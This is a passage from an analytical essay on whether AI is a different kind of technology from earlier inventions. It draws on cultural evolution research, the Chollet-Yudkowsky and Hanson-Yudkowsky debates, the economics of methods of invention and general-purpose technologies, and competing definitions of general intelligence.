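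If each learner has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing at least as well as the teacher, the chance that nobody does is under 1% in a generation of 5,000 learners and about 61% in a generation of 500. The smaller group will probably lose the skill, even though its members are just as intelligent.

Archaeologists had argued that the Tasmanians' technology became simpler after rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich used the model to explain this as the result of losing contact with a large pool of people to learn from.

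Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, tested the idea on islands, where population size is fairly clear. Two earlier tests had found no support, but both used mainland groups and lacked data on their contact with neighbours. Kline and Boyd compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten Pacific island groups around the time Europeans arrived, scoring each tool by its number of working parts. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one and a baited bamboo crab trap as 16. The larger populations, such as Hawaii's 275,000 people, had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones.

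*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found the same pattern in 40 farming and herding groups. But Collard also worked with Vaesen on the main critique of the idea.

Part of that critique is that the model's result depends on everyone copying the best person available. If people copy only a parent, or do whatever most others do, the link between population size and skill disappears. Studies of small societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents. People can also make up for the loss of a gifted teacher by practising more.

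Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the history. The bone point is the only type of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up, probably around 4,000 years ago. Bone points were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians continued to make woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, which were all harder to produce. So it's doubtful that their technology declined in general.

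Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause. Only two found the predicted link: Kline and Boyd's, and one of small-scale food producers by Collard's team. Four of the others found that toolkits varied only with environmental risk, such as the danger that food will run out. Neither of the two positive studies checked whether larger societies had better tools because they had more specialists. Support was still weak in 2024, when *Expanding the causal menu* quoted a finding that more than two-thirds of the tests don't support the population hypothesis.

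*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) reports a laboratory experiment that points the same way. Successive groups of people made paper planes after seeing planes by one, two or four earlier makers. The planes flew further over the generations only when people had a single maker to learn from, and even then the improvement was about the same as among people working alone. Four models to copy may have been too many for people to keep in mind.

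This evidence weakens the case that population size explains the differences in technology, but it doesn't support the theory that intelligence does, because the rival explanations are risk, specialisation and mobility. The paper plane results do suggest that individual trial and error matters more than some accounts of culture allow, since someone has to make a better plane before others can copy it.

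### Chollet's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, the creator of the Keras neural network software, applied the cultural view to AI in a 2017 essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that a brain is only one part of a system, along with a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Children who grow up in the wild, he wrote, never develop human intelligence. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have known one language of perhaps 5,000 words and never learned to read. He added that people with extremely high IQs don't solve the great unsolved problems and take over the world, as they would if brains mattered most. Chollet concluded that civilisation as a whole will build superhuman AI, and that no such AI could build a better one by itself, any more than a single person could.

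Yudkowsky replies to the point about wild children that evolution lets a brain rely on whatever is always there. The visual part of the brain doesn't develop properly without light in childhood, but that doesn't mean light contains the instructions for seeing. In the same way, we can't infer from children's need for other people how much of human intelligence is stored in the culture around them. He replies to the point about high IQs that all human brains are nearly the same. Einstein's wasn't 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster, so we can learn little from the lives of geniuses about what a machine with such advantages could do.

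Both replies seem right, but they only show that Chollet hasn't ruled such a machine out. For positive evidence, Yudkowsky turns to the board game Go. Human players built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, and even the most talented person couldn't rediscover that knowledge alone and then beat a professional. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind, surpassed all that accumulated knowledge in three days by playing against itself, without studying any human games.

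Vinding answers, in *When Machines Improve Machines* and a related essay, that AlphaGo Zero's short training time leaves out the decades of work by many people on the hardware and the algorithm. He adds that such programs learn by resource-intensive trial and error, with readily available feedback. A Go program can play millions of games and get a clear result from each, whereas someone inventing a drug has to wait to find out whether it works. AlphaGo Zero therefore shows that a machine can do without human culture in at least one field, but that field suits machines unusually well.

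Yudkowsky's other example is a chess game in which the world's best player, Garry Kasparov, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. He takes this to show that human minds combine badly, because speech carries little information from one brain to another. The game does show that a thousand brains together aren't a thousand times as capable as one. But Kasparov had studied games by generations of earlier players, so he too drew on chess culture.

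The two men also disagree about what more brainpower would do now. Chollet thought that human brains had never been an important limit on progress in AI. Yudkowsky asks us to imagine AI researchers thinking 1,000 times faster, with access to computers but no new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that AI would then progress perhaps 50 times as fast. Brains have hardly changed since 1517, so they can't explain much of the change since then, but it doesn't follow that changing them would have no effect.

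### Tools, companies and "techne"

Other critics accept that a machine could be extremely intelligent but deny that this would give it much power. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, including with technology. Human techne has improved enormously throughout history, even though human intelligence has stayed about the same.

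Techne also varies more from person to person than intelligence does. Jebari and Lundborg infer that if machines overtake human techne, the change will probably be drawn out, not explosive, and that human organisations could keep AI under control. Their reasoning seems to be that a machine might overtake a person with bare hands long before it overtakes one with a well-equipped laboratory. This is sensible if the machine has to build up its own equipment, but less convincing if people let it use the laboratory straight away, as they would a new employee.

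Vinding similarly distinguishes cognitive ability from the ability to achieve goals. He writes that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, our cars would be no faster and our power stations no more efficient. Clever people also couldn't improve such machines without limit, because most already run at 15 to 40% of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, which leaves room for only a couple of doublings. He grants that smarter people might improve technology faster. His limit also applies better to engines than to technologies such as vaccines, where the gap between what exists and what is possible may be much wider.

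The software engineer Ramez Naam, whom Vinding quotes at length, argues that superhuman intelligences already exist in the form of groups of people working together with software and huge stores of written knowledge. At the chip maker Intel, for example, large teams use the company's own chips to design the next ones, a job no engineer could do alone. Vinding goes further and treats the whole world economy as the real inventor, with human ingenuity as one component among many.

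Bostrom didn't count the scientific community as a superintelligence because it's too loosely connected to be a single intellect. That's a reasonable way to use the word, but it doesn't help with the first premise. If groups invented the microprocessor, the intelligence that produced it belonged to groups, even if they don't count as superintelligences.

### AI as a cultural technology

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the psychologist Alison Gopnik, with Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, apply the cultural view to AI itself in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). They argue that large AI models, such as those behind chatbots, are a new way for people to use information that other people have gathered, as writing, print and internet search were. They also argue that these models aren't intelligent agents and won't become agents just by getting larger.

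The models also reorganise information, as markets and governments do. A price sums up much about supply and demand that buyers don't need to understand, and a language model sums up an enormous body of text in a form that people can query. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

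Farrell and Shalizi (2026) develop the social side of this in *AI as Social Technology*, where they call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. In their view, the singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution. Markets, bureaucracies and democracy already let millions of strangers use their accumulated knowledge together, which makes humanity what the economic historian Brad DeLong calls an "anthology intelligence". Farrell and Shalizi see AI as a new way of doing the same thing.

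The most serious challenge to the idea of AI as a new mind is that much of what a language model can do comes from people's writing. One commenter on the chimpanzee post suggests that someone with today's code and computing power in 1950 might not have got much out of them, because there was no internet to train on.

The description of AI models as a kind of library has held up less well. Farrell and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that AI systems were still very far from matching the human ability to build new models of the world and revise them based on evidence. AFP reported that in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of its models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. No library contained a disproof, although the models could hardly have found one without the mathematics people had written down. Farrell and Shalizi also say that their focus on language models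 plays down scientific uses of AI such as protein folding, but those uses matter most to a claim about invention.

The cultural view is closer to Yudkowsky's than it first appears. Farrell and colleagues reject the picture of AI as a mind, but they agree that it belongs in a different group from the steam engine. They say that the effects of cultural technologies are markedly different from those of steam or electricity, and that science itself grew out of new cultural technologies, including coffee houses, fast mail and journals. They also accept that culture needs individuals who come up with new ideas, since otherwise there would be nothing worth imitating, and that a future AI system could in principle come up with such ideas.

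*The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) describes language models as both products of cultural evolution and new agents within it. On this view, culture evolves through three processes: people create things, pass them on and select which ones to keep. Printing mostly changed how people passed things on, whereas AI may come to play a part in all three processes.

### Copies that share what they learn

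One reply to the claim that culture produced human technology is that machines could be extremely good at culture. Yudkowsky points out that every newborn has to start from scratch because nobody can copy knowledge into a child. A commenter on the chimpanzee post estimates that training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, while an AI system could copy itself in seconds or minutes. Others add that software doesn't age, that copies could update one another's memories, and that language models already train on far more text than anyone could read.

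In Henrich's model, groups lose skills because learners copy them badly. Software can be copied exactly, so a skill that one system had acquired would never be lost because no learner was good enough to pick it up. A system that could compare thousands of earlier designs at once might also avoid whatever overwhelmed the people making paper planes. In these respects, AI would make the collective process larger and more reliable, and it could do so from within human culture.

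However, improvements come from the occasional learner who does better than the teacher, not from perfect copying, and a million near-identical copies may include few such learners. Farrell and colleagues warn that large models are most accurate about situations common in their training data and least accurate about rare or new ones. They suggest building "society-like" groups of different models that argue with each other.

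The chimpanzee post raises a different doubt. People accumulate knowledge, whereas chimpanzees hardly do. AI may accumulate it much better than people, but that could matter less than the difference between accumulating it and not. Another commenter answers that speed alone could be overwhelming, and imagines someone who wakes up for one day a month while everyone else carries on as usual, and who is lost after a few such days. This seems persuasive if machines can make discoveries at that pace, but much less so if they have to wait for the same experiments as people.

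### Whose intelligence?

The first premise is false if "intelligence" means the innate power of individual brains and "technology" means the technology of the last 10,000 years. It's much more plausible if intelligence can belong to groups. A group is intelligent in this sense to the extent that its members can find new ideas, test them, keep the good ones and pass them on. Individual talent helps with all of this, but so do schools, journals and writing.

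The definition of intelligence shouldn't include every tool a group owns. If a country's mines and power stations count as part of its intelligence, then "intelligence produces technology" means little more than "technology produces technology".

The rest of the argument then has to use "intelligence" in the same way. Vinding complains that people switch between using it to mean thinking power and using it to mean the ability to achieve goals, so that more of the first seems to guarantee more of the second. Someone could make that mistake here by crediting groups with past inventions and then assuming that a machine with a very high IQ must add to what groups can do. Such a machine would add little if nobody could check or use its results, while a mediocre one might add a lot if it pointed every laboratory to useful work in other fields.

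This reading of the premise also makes AI look less unusual. Writing and printing improved how groups keep ideas and pass them on, so they too changed what produces technology.

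## Have earlier inventions also changed how inventions are made?

Yudkowsky left AI off the graph of ordinary progress because it acts on what produces the other technologies on the graph. If printing also changed what produces technology, AI is not the first invention to do so, and the printing press should be left off too. The same probably applies to the university and the computer.

In 1925 the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote that the greatest invention of the nineteenth century was "the invention of the method of invention". He thought that people could understand the period by ignoring railways, telegraphs and synthetic dyes and concentrating on the method behind them, a disciplined way of getting from a scientific idea to a finished product by attacking one difficulty after another. His argument is close to Yudkowsky's, except that he attributes the other inventions to organised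 research by people.

### Corn, lenses and laboratories

Economists now use Whitehead's phrase for any technique or tool that makes it easier to produce many other inventions. Their standard example is hybrid corn, which the economist Zvi Griliches studied in 1957. A breeder crosses four inbred lines of corn in two pairs, then crosses the two pairs' offspring with each other. The resulting seed yields far more than the inbred lines. A breeder in another state can repeat the procedure with different lines to suit the local soil and climate.

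Griliches therefore called the double cross "the invention of a method of inventing", as Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019) recount in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*. Before breeders understood hybrids, they put most of their effort into better ways of self-fertilising corn. The new method changed what they tried as well as how quickly they got results.

Lenses are an older example. Spectacle lenses are ordinary products that help people see, but lenses in microscopes and telescopes also let scientists study things nobody had known existed. One invention can therefore be both a product and part of what produces other inventions, which makes Yudkowsky's distinction between the two harder to draw.

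In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) trace the phrase "method of invention" to Whitehead and list other examples, chosen by their own judgement. Some help people observe, such as the compound microscope (1620) and the DNA sequencer (1973). Others help people analyse, like the mainframe computer, or communicate, like Gutenberg's press and the internet. The list also includes ways of organising people, such as the first scientific societies and the research laboratory that General Electric opened in 1900.

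The industrial laboratory seems the closest precedent for AI. A company that relied on independent inventors had to take what they came up with, whereas a company with its own laboratory could get more research by hiring more scientists. This added to the intelligence at work on technology, and AI only has to do the same to satisfy the argument's second premise. But laboratories could add intelligence only slowly, because every new scientist first had to grow up and go through school.

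Many research tools fall short of this. A new material might make one step in drug research cheaper and change nothing else. The OncoMouse, a mouse genetically engineered for cancer research, changed how biomedical researchers work, but it doesn't help engineers design aircraft.

### General-purpose technologies

Electricity isn't on Baily and colleagues' list of methods of invention, although it transformed almost every industry. Economists put it in another category, general-purpose technologies, which Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described in 1995. Such a technology has three marks:

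- Many sectors of the economy use it.
- It keeps improving.
- It prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it.

In early factories, a steam engine drove all the machines through a system of belts. Electric motors saved energy and also freed owners from arranging the machines around the belts. Better factory layouts were a further invention, which the motors' makers didn't have to think of.

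The third mark can create a feedback loop, as Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb explain in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*. A better steam engine makes it worthwhile to design steamships, and demand from shipbuilders then encourages engineers to improve the engine. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory, this loop distinguishes general-purpose technologies from other useful ones. So feedback isn't unique to AI either, though nobody has suggested that steam engines were close to the threshold at which improvement leads to further improvement without limit.

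Baily and colleagues list printing, the computer and the internet in both categories, but the categories describe different contributions. Electricity gave inventors in many industries something new to build with, whereas the microscope gave scientists a better way to find things out.

### What papers and patents show

According to Cockburn and colleagues, where AI fits depends on the kind of AI. Symbolic systems follow rules that people have written down. Robots sense and act on their surroundings. Learning systems adjust themselves until their predictions match the data, and the most successful use deep learning, or neural networks with many layers. The table shows how Cockburn and colleagues classified some examples.

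| | Not a method of invention | Method of invention |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow use** | Industrial robots | Programs that analyse brain scans |
| **General-purpose** | Robots that react to their surroundings, such as self-driving cars | Deep learning |

They then looked for evidence in 95,840 scientific publications and 13,615 US patents on AI, nearly all from the 25 years after 1990. If deep learning was becoming a general-purpose technology, people outside computer science should have started publishing on it, and they had. By the end of 2015, nearly two-thirds of all AI publications were in other fields. Applied papers on learning systems had more than doubled in seven years and made up almost half of the total.

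The growth was uneven across fields. Between 2004–2006 and 2013–2015, the number of papers on learning systems rose from 271 to 970 in neuroscience and from 231 to 516 in medicine, but slipped from 417 to 414 in mathematics. The patent evidence is also less clear, since robotics still had more patents than learning systems in 2014.

This is good evidence that learning systems were spreading across the sciences. It is much weaker evidence that they were a method of invention, because a paper about neural networks in a radiology journal may describe a product for reading scans that doesn't change how anyone does research. Paper counts were also a poor guide to where AI would matter. They showed no growth in mathematics, where AI had made some of its clearest discoveries by late 2026.

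Cockburn and colleagues relied mostly on examples and historical comparison to support the claim that deep learning is a method of invention. One example was Atomwise, a start-up that used neural networks to predict which molecules would make promising drugs. No drug found this way had yet reached the market. In the working paper that preceded the chapter, Cockburn and colleagues predicted that research would shift from routine, labour-intensive work to prediction from very large datasets.

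They also wrote that there had been only a handful of general-purpose methods of invention before, and that each had enormous effects. On this view, AI is unusual but has precedents, including lenses and digital computing.

### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope?

Baily and colleagues, who work at the Brookings Institution and the US Federal Reserve, asked a similar question about generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or computer code on request. They compared it with three inventions:

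- **The light bulb** made work safer and easier wherever people installed it. Once every workplace had one, there was nothing more to gain, so it had a level effect.
- **The dynamo**, a machine that turns motion into electricity, was a general-purpose technology. Its effect on growth lasted longer because it kept improving and people kept finding new uses for it.
- **The microscope** was a method of invention, which made research itself more productive.

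They concluded that generative AI has the characteristics of both a dynamo and a microscope.

The strongest evidence that AI resembles the dynamo is how much it has improved. Between 2007 and 2024, the price of a given amount of computing on Nvidia's consumer graphics chips fell by about 98%. Better algorithms also halved the cost of training a model of a given size roughly every eight months. Baily and colleagues also found many inventions that build on AI, including chatbots, software that connects AI models to robots, and new ways of designing products.

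Evidence of wide use was weaker when they wrote. In 2024, a US Census Bureau survey found that about 7% of firms were using AI to produce goods or services, while a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, mostly of large corporations, put the figure at 72%. The results differ largely because the firms and questions were different. Slow adoption does little to weaken the case for AI here, because electricity also spread slowly.

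Baily and colleagues compare generative AI to the microscope, describing how it could help with each of the four kinds of work on their list of methods of invention. Astronomers can use it to fill in the imperfect parts of an image of a distant galaxy. Social scientists can study a language model to find biases in the text it learned from. Generative AI can also draft grant applications and help build "digital twins", which are simulations that replace some experiments on real objects or patients.

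They also looked for signs that researchers were using AI. People in the life, physical and social sciences made up 0.9% of US workers but an estimated 6.4% of requests to Anthropic's model Claude came from them. Each quarter, about 60 public companies mentioned AI in connection with research when they spoke to investors. The number of US patents related to AI rose by half after 2018 and stayed at that level.

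None of these figures measures whether research became more productive. Patents on AI mostly reflect research *on* AI, not research done *with* it. Tasks directly related to scientific discovery made up only 0.9% of requests to Claude, so scientists were presumably using it mostly for other things, such as programming. Early drafts of Baily and colleagues' paper cited a study that seemed to show AI greatly speeding up the discovery of new materials. They removed it after the university of the study's author questioned whether the work was genuine, and wrote that credible evidence on the subject was still needed.

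Their evidence on AI that does research by itself is out of date. They cited an early 2025 evaluation of The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana that writes whole research papers for as little as $15 each. Five of its twelve experiments failed because of coding errors, and some of its papers contained made-up results. By the autumn of 2026, AI models were settling mathematical questions that had been open for decades.

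### Two per cent a year

US income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for about 150 years, making Americans nearly 20 times as rich as they were at the start. During this time the country adopted electric power, the industrial laboratory, the computer and the internet. Growth varied widely from decade to decade, but it never moved to a permanently higher rate.

It's hard to find in the growth record the sustained increase in productivity growth that Baily and colleagues attribute to methods of invention. This is a problem for the view that a technology that acts on invention must change the pace of everything else. If the industrial laboratory had permanently added half a percentage point to growth and the computer had added another half, a country that was growing at 2% in 1890 would now be growing at 3%, and its income would double every 23 years.

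One possible explanation is that each new method only made up for the fading of an older one. Factories ran out of gains from electricity, and then computers came along. Baily and colleagues warn that the same could apply to generative AI. Past advances in information technology, including earlier kinds of AI, are already part of the growth trend, and as their effects wear off, generative AI has to replace them before it can raise growth above that trend. On this view, the computer may have had a huge effect on growth, because without it growth would have fallen to 1%. This is plausible but difficult to test, since nobody can observe the twentieth century without computers.

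Someone who believes AI is different can give another explanation: human researchers were always the limit. Earlier tools made researchers more productive but couldn't replace them. If that's right, the steady 2% is weak evidence about what would happen with a machine that can. Whether growth would take off in that case is a question for growth theory. But anyone who accepts this explanation must also accept that changing how people invent, even as much as the computer did, isn't enough to change the trend.

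The sceptic also has to explain why growth rose to its modern rate of 2%. It was close to zero for most of history, and the rise came around the time that Whitehead's method of invention was taking shape. The record since then shows that such a change is rare, but doesn't rule out another.

### Hanson's imaginary company

In November 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in a blog exchange, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Hanson began by observing that people use tools to improve other tools, often in circles, so that one tool helps to improve a second, which helps to improve the first. Sometimes a set of tools improves very quickly this way. But he wrote that these "storms" usually run out, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

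He then asked his readers to imagine being investors pitched by a company called UberTool. It planned to spend millions on a set of tools that were especially good at improving one another, and to keep the improvements to itself until its costs were low enough for it to take over most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

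Hanson thought that one real person had come close to trying this. In 1962, Douglas Engelbart, an American computer scientist, proposed using computers to make people better at solving complex problems, including the problem of building better computer tools. He wanted a whole way of working that combined hunches and trial and error with powerful concepts and "high-powered electronic aids", rather than "isolated clever tricks" (quoted in Nielsen's 2015 slides).

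Engelbart's team was far ahead of its time. In 1968 it gave the public its first look at the computer mouse, along with video conferencing, email and hypertext, the linked documents that later made up the web. That makes it a good test of whether tools that improve tools can make a small group unstoppable. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. In his post *Friendly Teams*, Hanson observed that the tools didn't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools.

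Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had seen modern software. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. He then asked Yudkowsky why, if the UberTool plan is unreasonable, anyone should believe that a small team of AIs, or a single one, could improve itself until it took over the world.

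### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's first reaction to the comparison was "What on Earth? With a mouse?" He took it more seriously after reading some of Engelbart's proposal, but argued in the post "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive" that the loop had been far too weak.

His main reason was that computers helped with only a small part of thinking. Engelbart was rightly excited about being able to cut and paste text. But suppose he overestimated the share of a writer's work spent dealing with the typewriter by a factor of ten. Then a tool he expected to make writers 20% more productive would make them only 2% more productive. Most of the work is coming up with good sentences and arguments, which the brain does in ways nobody can see or adjust.

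Yudkowsky compared this to a compiler, a program that turns the code people write into instructions for a computer. An optimising compiler can process its own code and become 50% faster. Processing its code again makes it no faster, because the first speedup didn't make it better at optimising. Office software could likewise make people much more productive without making them much better at inventing the next generation of office software.

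A small team's second problem is that most of the progress it relies on comes from elsewhere. If UberTool creates 1% of the technology it uses, making its staff 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson that Engelbart would have failed if he had tried to outrun the rest of the world. But Yudkowsky thought it would be "a different story" if the tool were itself a mind and could take over more and more of outsiders' intellectual work.

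Hanson had already objected to part of this in the comments on an earlier post. He asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that modern computer tools made an office worker only 10% more productive than one in 1950, even at creating better computer tools. He also asked why only changes to the mind should count as "recursive", when so many other inventions have made it easier to invent things. Yudkowsky answered that the key factor is how much of the improvement goes back into making better tools. He doubted that computer science would be very far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

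The mouse example favors Yudkowsky's argument, and his percentages are guesses. Computers as a whole have contributed far more to their own improvement, as Intel's use of its own chips shows, and Hanson seems right to call this recursive. But the history of computing also partly supports Yudkowsky. The loop was strong and ran for decades, and the economy still grew at about 2% a year, as we would expect if every improvement still depended on human engineers, who didn't get faster along with the chips.

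Engelbart's failure suggests that a small group with better tools won't leave everyone else behind, which was Hanson's main concern, but it doesn't show that better tools have little effect on invention in general. Engelbart's ideas spread, and people all over the world now use them to build software. AI could transform research everywhere without any single company or machine getting far ahead.

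### Who has the ideas?

The mathematician Terence Tao and the art scholar Tanya Klowden give a more recent version of Yudkowsky's distinction in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026). They write that earlier new tools for mathematicians and scientists, including the internet, scientific computing and typesetting software, "mostly affected secondary aspects of the profession", such as how people communicate their results. They argue that modern AI, by contrast, can automate large parts of the creative process itself, including writing proofs and proposing theories.

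The same paper calls AI "a natural evolution of human tools". The two claims are compatible because AI can serve the same purposes as earlier tools, which helped people create, organise and share ideas, while also doing some of the work those tools left to people.

The distinction between old and new tools is less clear than this suggests. Outside mathematics, some earlier tools were essential, since nobody could study bacteria without microscopes. Even in mathematics, the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map, relied on a computer to check far more cases than a person could. And Klowden and Tao's definition of AI includes chess engines and older programs that prove theorems, so the new tools include some that have existed for decades.

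Still, the mathematicians behind the 1976 proof worked out the strategy and gave the computer the tedious part. In March 2026, Klowden and Tao thought deep conjectures were still beyond an AI working entirely by itself, but they expected AI to greatly help mathematicians trying to solve them. By the end of October, AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. Supplying the central idea of a proof is much closer to the mathematicians' work in 1976 than to their computer's.

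AI isn't unique in changing how inventions are made, because printing, lenses and industrial laboratories did too. If AI is different, it must be because it can replace the inventor. All the earlier methods needed people to use them, and many gave those people more to do. The telescope created work for astronomers, and the industrial laboratory created a profession.

People were already handing whole tasks to AI in early 2025. According to Baily and colleagues, in about half of their requests to Claude, programmers asked it to do a task for them rather than with them. For economists, the share was under a quarter. This is a step towards replacing people, but the tasks left to people still limit the pace of invention. An AI that could replace people only in mathematics would be the best method of invention mathematicians had ever had, but biologists and engineers would still lack an equivalent.

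## Does the difference lie in being general, or could narrow tools do the same?

An AI system that could take over research in every field would clearly be a different kind of technology from the microscope. But a large enough collection of narrow tools might do the same work, with one program for proteins, another for storms, and so on. In that case, AI would be a different kind of technology even if no single system were general.

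### What "general" could mean

Many researchers say their goal is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI that matches people in all areas. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight notions of generality in machine learning and criticizes most papers for never defining the word, even when their argument depends on it. The list includes the variety of tasks a system performs, the variety of data it handles, and whether it can cope with tasks that weren't in its training. A system can have one of these without the others. For example, a program that does 500 fixed tasks may be unable to learn another, and being able to learn almost anything doesn't guarantee that a program can do any of those tasks at the start.

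Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter gave a formal definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and write it like this:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent π can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and simpler environments get more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. Deep Blue scores poorly because chess is only one of infinitely many environments in the sum.

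Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since no program can work out K for every environment. K also depends on the programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a perverse choice of language can put an agent near the top or the bottom of the scale. The weights are also odd for practical purposes. A faithful simulation of a hospital would need an enormous program, so an agent gets almost no credit for being useful in one. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite universal intelligence as an example of a definition that looks purely technical but leaves out the social values behind it. This criticism seems fair, since someone has to decide which environments matter.

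Chollet, whose objection to the intelligence explosion came up earlier, proposed a different definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can raise a system's skill by adding training data or building the answers in. He instead measures how efficiently a system learns new skills across some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much it practiced, and how far the tasks differ from that practice. AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million games in three days of training. A person who reached the same strength after a few thousand games would be much more intelligent by this measure.

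Chollet made a set of coloured-grid puzzles to test this kind of learning. They require the solver to work out a rule from a few examples. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that the puzzles help much, because companies end up chasing high scores on them, as they do on other tests.

The two definitions can rank today's AI very differently. Language models do well on range but badly on efficiency, since they are trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Range seems to matter more for an argument about invention, because a new catalyst is equally useful to a chemist no matter how much training the model needed to find it. Efficiency becomes important where data are scarce, as with a disease that only 200 people have.

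### The "no free lunch" theorems

Some critics think mathematics rules out general intelligence. They cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s. Suppose a coin lands heads three times and a forecaster has to guess the next toss. If all 16 possible sequences of four tosses are equally likely, betting that the pattern will continue works as well as betting that it will break. The theorems likewise show that no method of learning or search does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, with every problem counting equally.

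Chollet's 2017 essay used the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that intelligence only makes sense relative to particular problems. Yudkowsky replied that we don't live in a universe chosen at random from all possible universes. Nearly all of the problems in the theorems' average are noise, with no pattern to find. Real problems share a great deal of structure. Objects persist, nearby places have similar weather, and the same chemistry works in every laboratory. A method that exploits this structure can beat its rivals on almost every problem people care about, even though it does worse on problems nobody will ever have. Legg and Hutter's formula uses the same idea by giving simple environments more weight.

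The theorems show that no system can be good at every logically possible problem, but they leave open whether one system could be good at physics, medicine and engineering.

### LeCun, Hassabis and Acemoglu

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS" in December 2025, The Decoder reported. He argued that people are highly specialised. They are good at getting around and dealing with one another, but terrible at chess compared with a computer. In his view, they seem general to themselves only because they can't conceive of most of the problems they can't solve.

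Hassabis replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but he thought that brains and the large models behind chatbots could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He added that it was remarkable that people had invented chess at all.

LeCun answered by calculating that a brain could encode only a vanishingly small share of the possible rules for sorting what the eye sees into two classes. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each carries one bit, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) such rules. A brain with 10¹⁴ connections, at 32 bits each, could encode at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) of them.

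The arithmetic is right, but almost all of those rules are noise, like most of the problems in the "no free lunch" average, and nobody needs a mind that can apply them. Hassabis's reply is also weak in one respect, because a laptop with unlimited time and memory can compute anything computable too, so this kind of generality doesn't distinguish it from a brain. Much of the disagreement is over the word "general". LeCun objects to using it for human-level ability, while Hassabis means something closer to what the argument about invention depends on, which is ability across the fields people work in.

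Hassabis and LeCun agreed more about the AI systems of the time. In January 2026, Fortune reported that both had said at Davos that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" it. Hassabis sounded more optimistic by Google's developer conference later that year, when, according to The Decoder, he thought AGI was possible within five years and saw humanity "standing in the foothills of the singularity". LeCun still denied that current AI was intelligent.

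Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made a related criticism in October 2026. He thinks people confuse intelligence with pursuing goals autonomously, which plants and insects also do. He considers intelligence general-purpose, holistic and usually well adapted to its surroundings. He suspects AI companies are instead building "distorted intelligence" by training models to satisfy measures that can't fully specify what people want. He expects such a model to be a "brittle house of cards" that malfunctions more as people demand more from it.

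Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, replied that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted, and that this combination is what writers on AI safety have traditionally worried about. He's right that the two are compatible, since a chess program with a badly chosen goal would still play excellent chess. But Acemoglu's point about brittleness is partly about ability. A model that fails whenever its task differs much from its training isn't general, however impressive its results are elsewhere.

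### Two narrow systems

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape a protein folds into, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding a single shape by experiment can take months or years. The second version was described by Jumper and colleagues in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021). In an international contest, its median error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. By 2022, DeepMind and its partners had published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins.

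People did much of the work behind AlphaFold. Experimenters had spent decades determining the roughly 170,000 protein structures it learned from. DeepMind's engineers also designed the network around what biologists knew about proteins, such as that parts of a protein that touch tend to evolve together. Biologists still decide which proteins to study and how to use the predictions.

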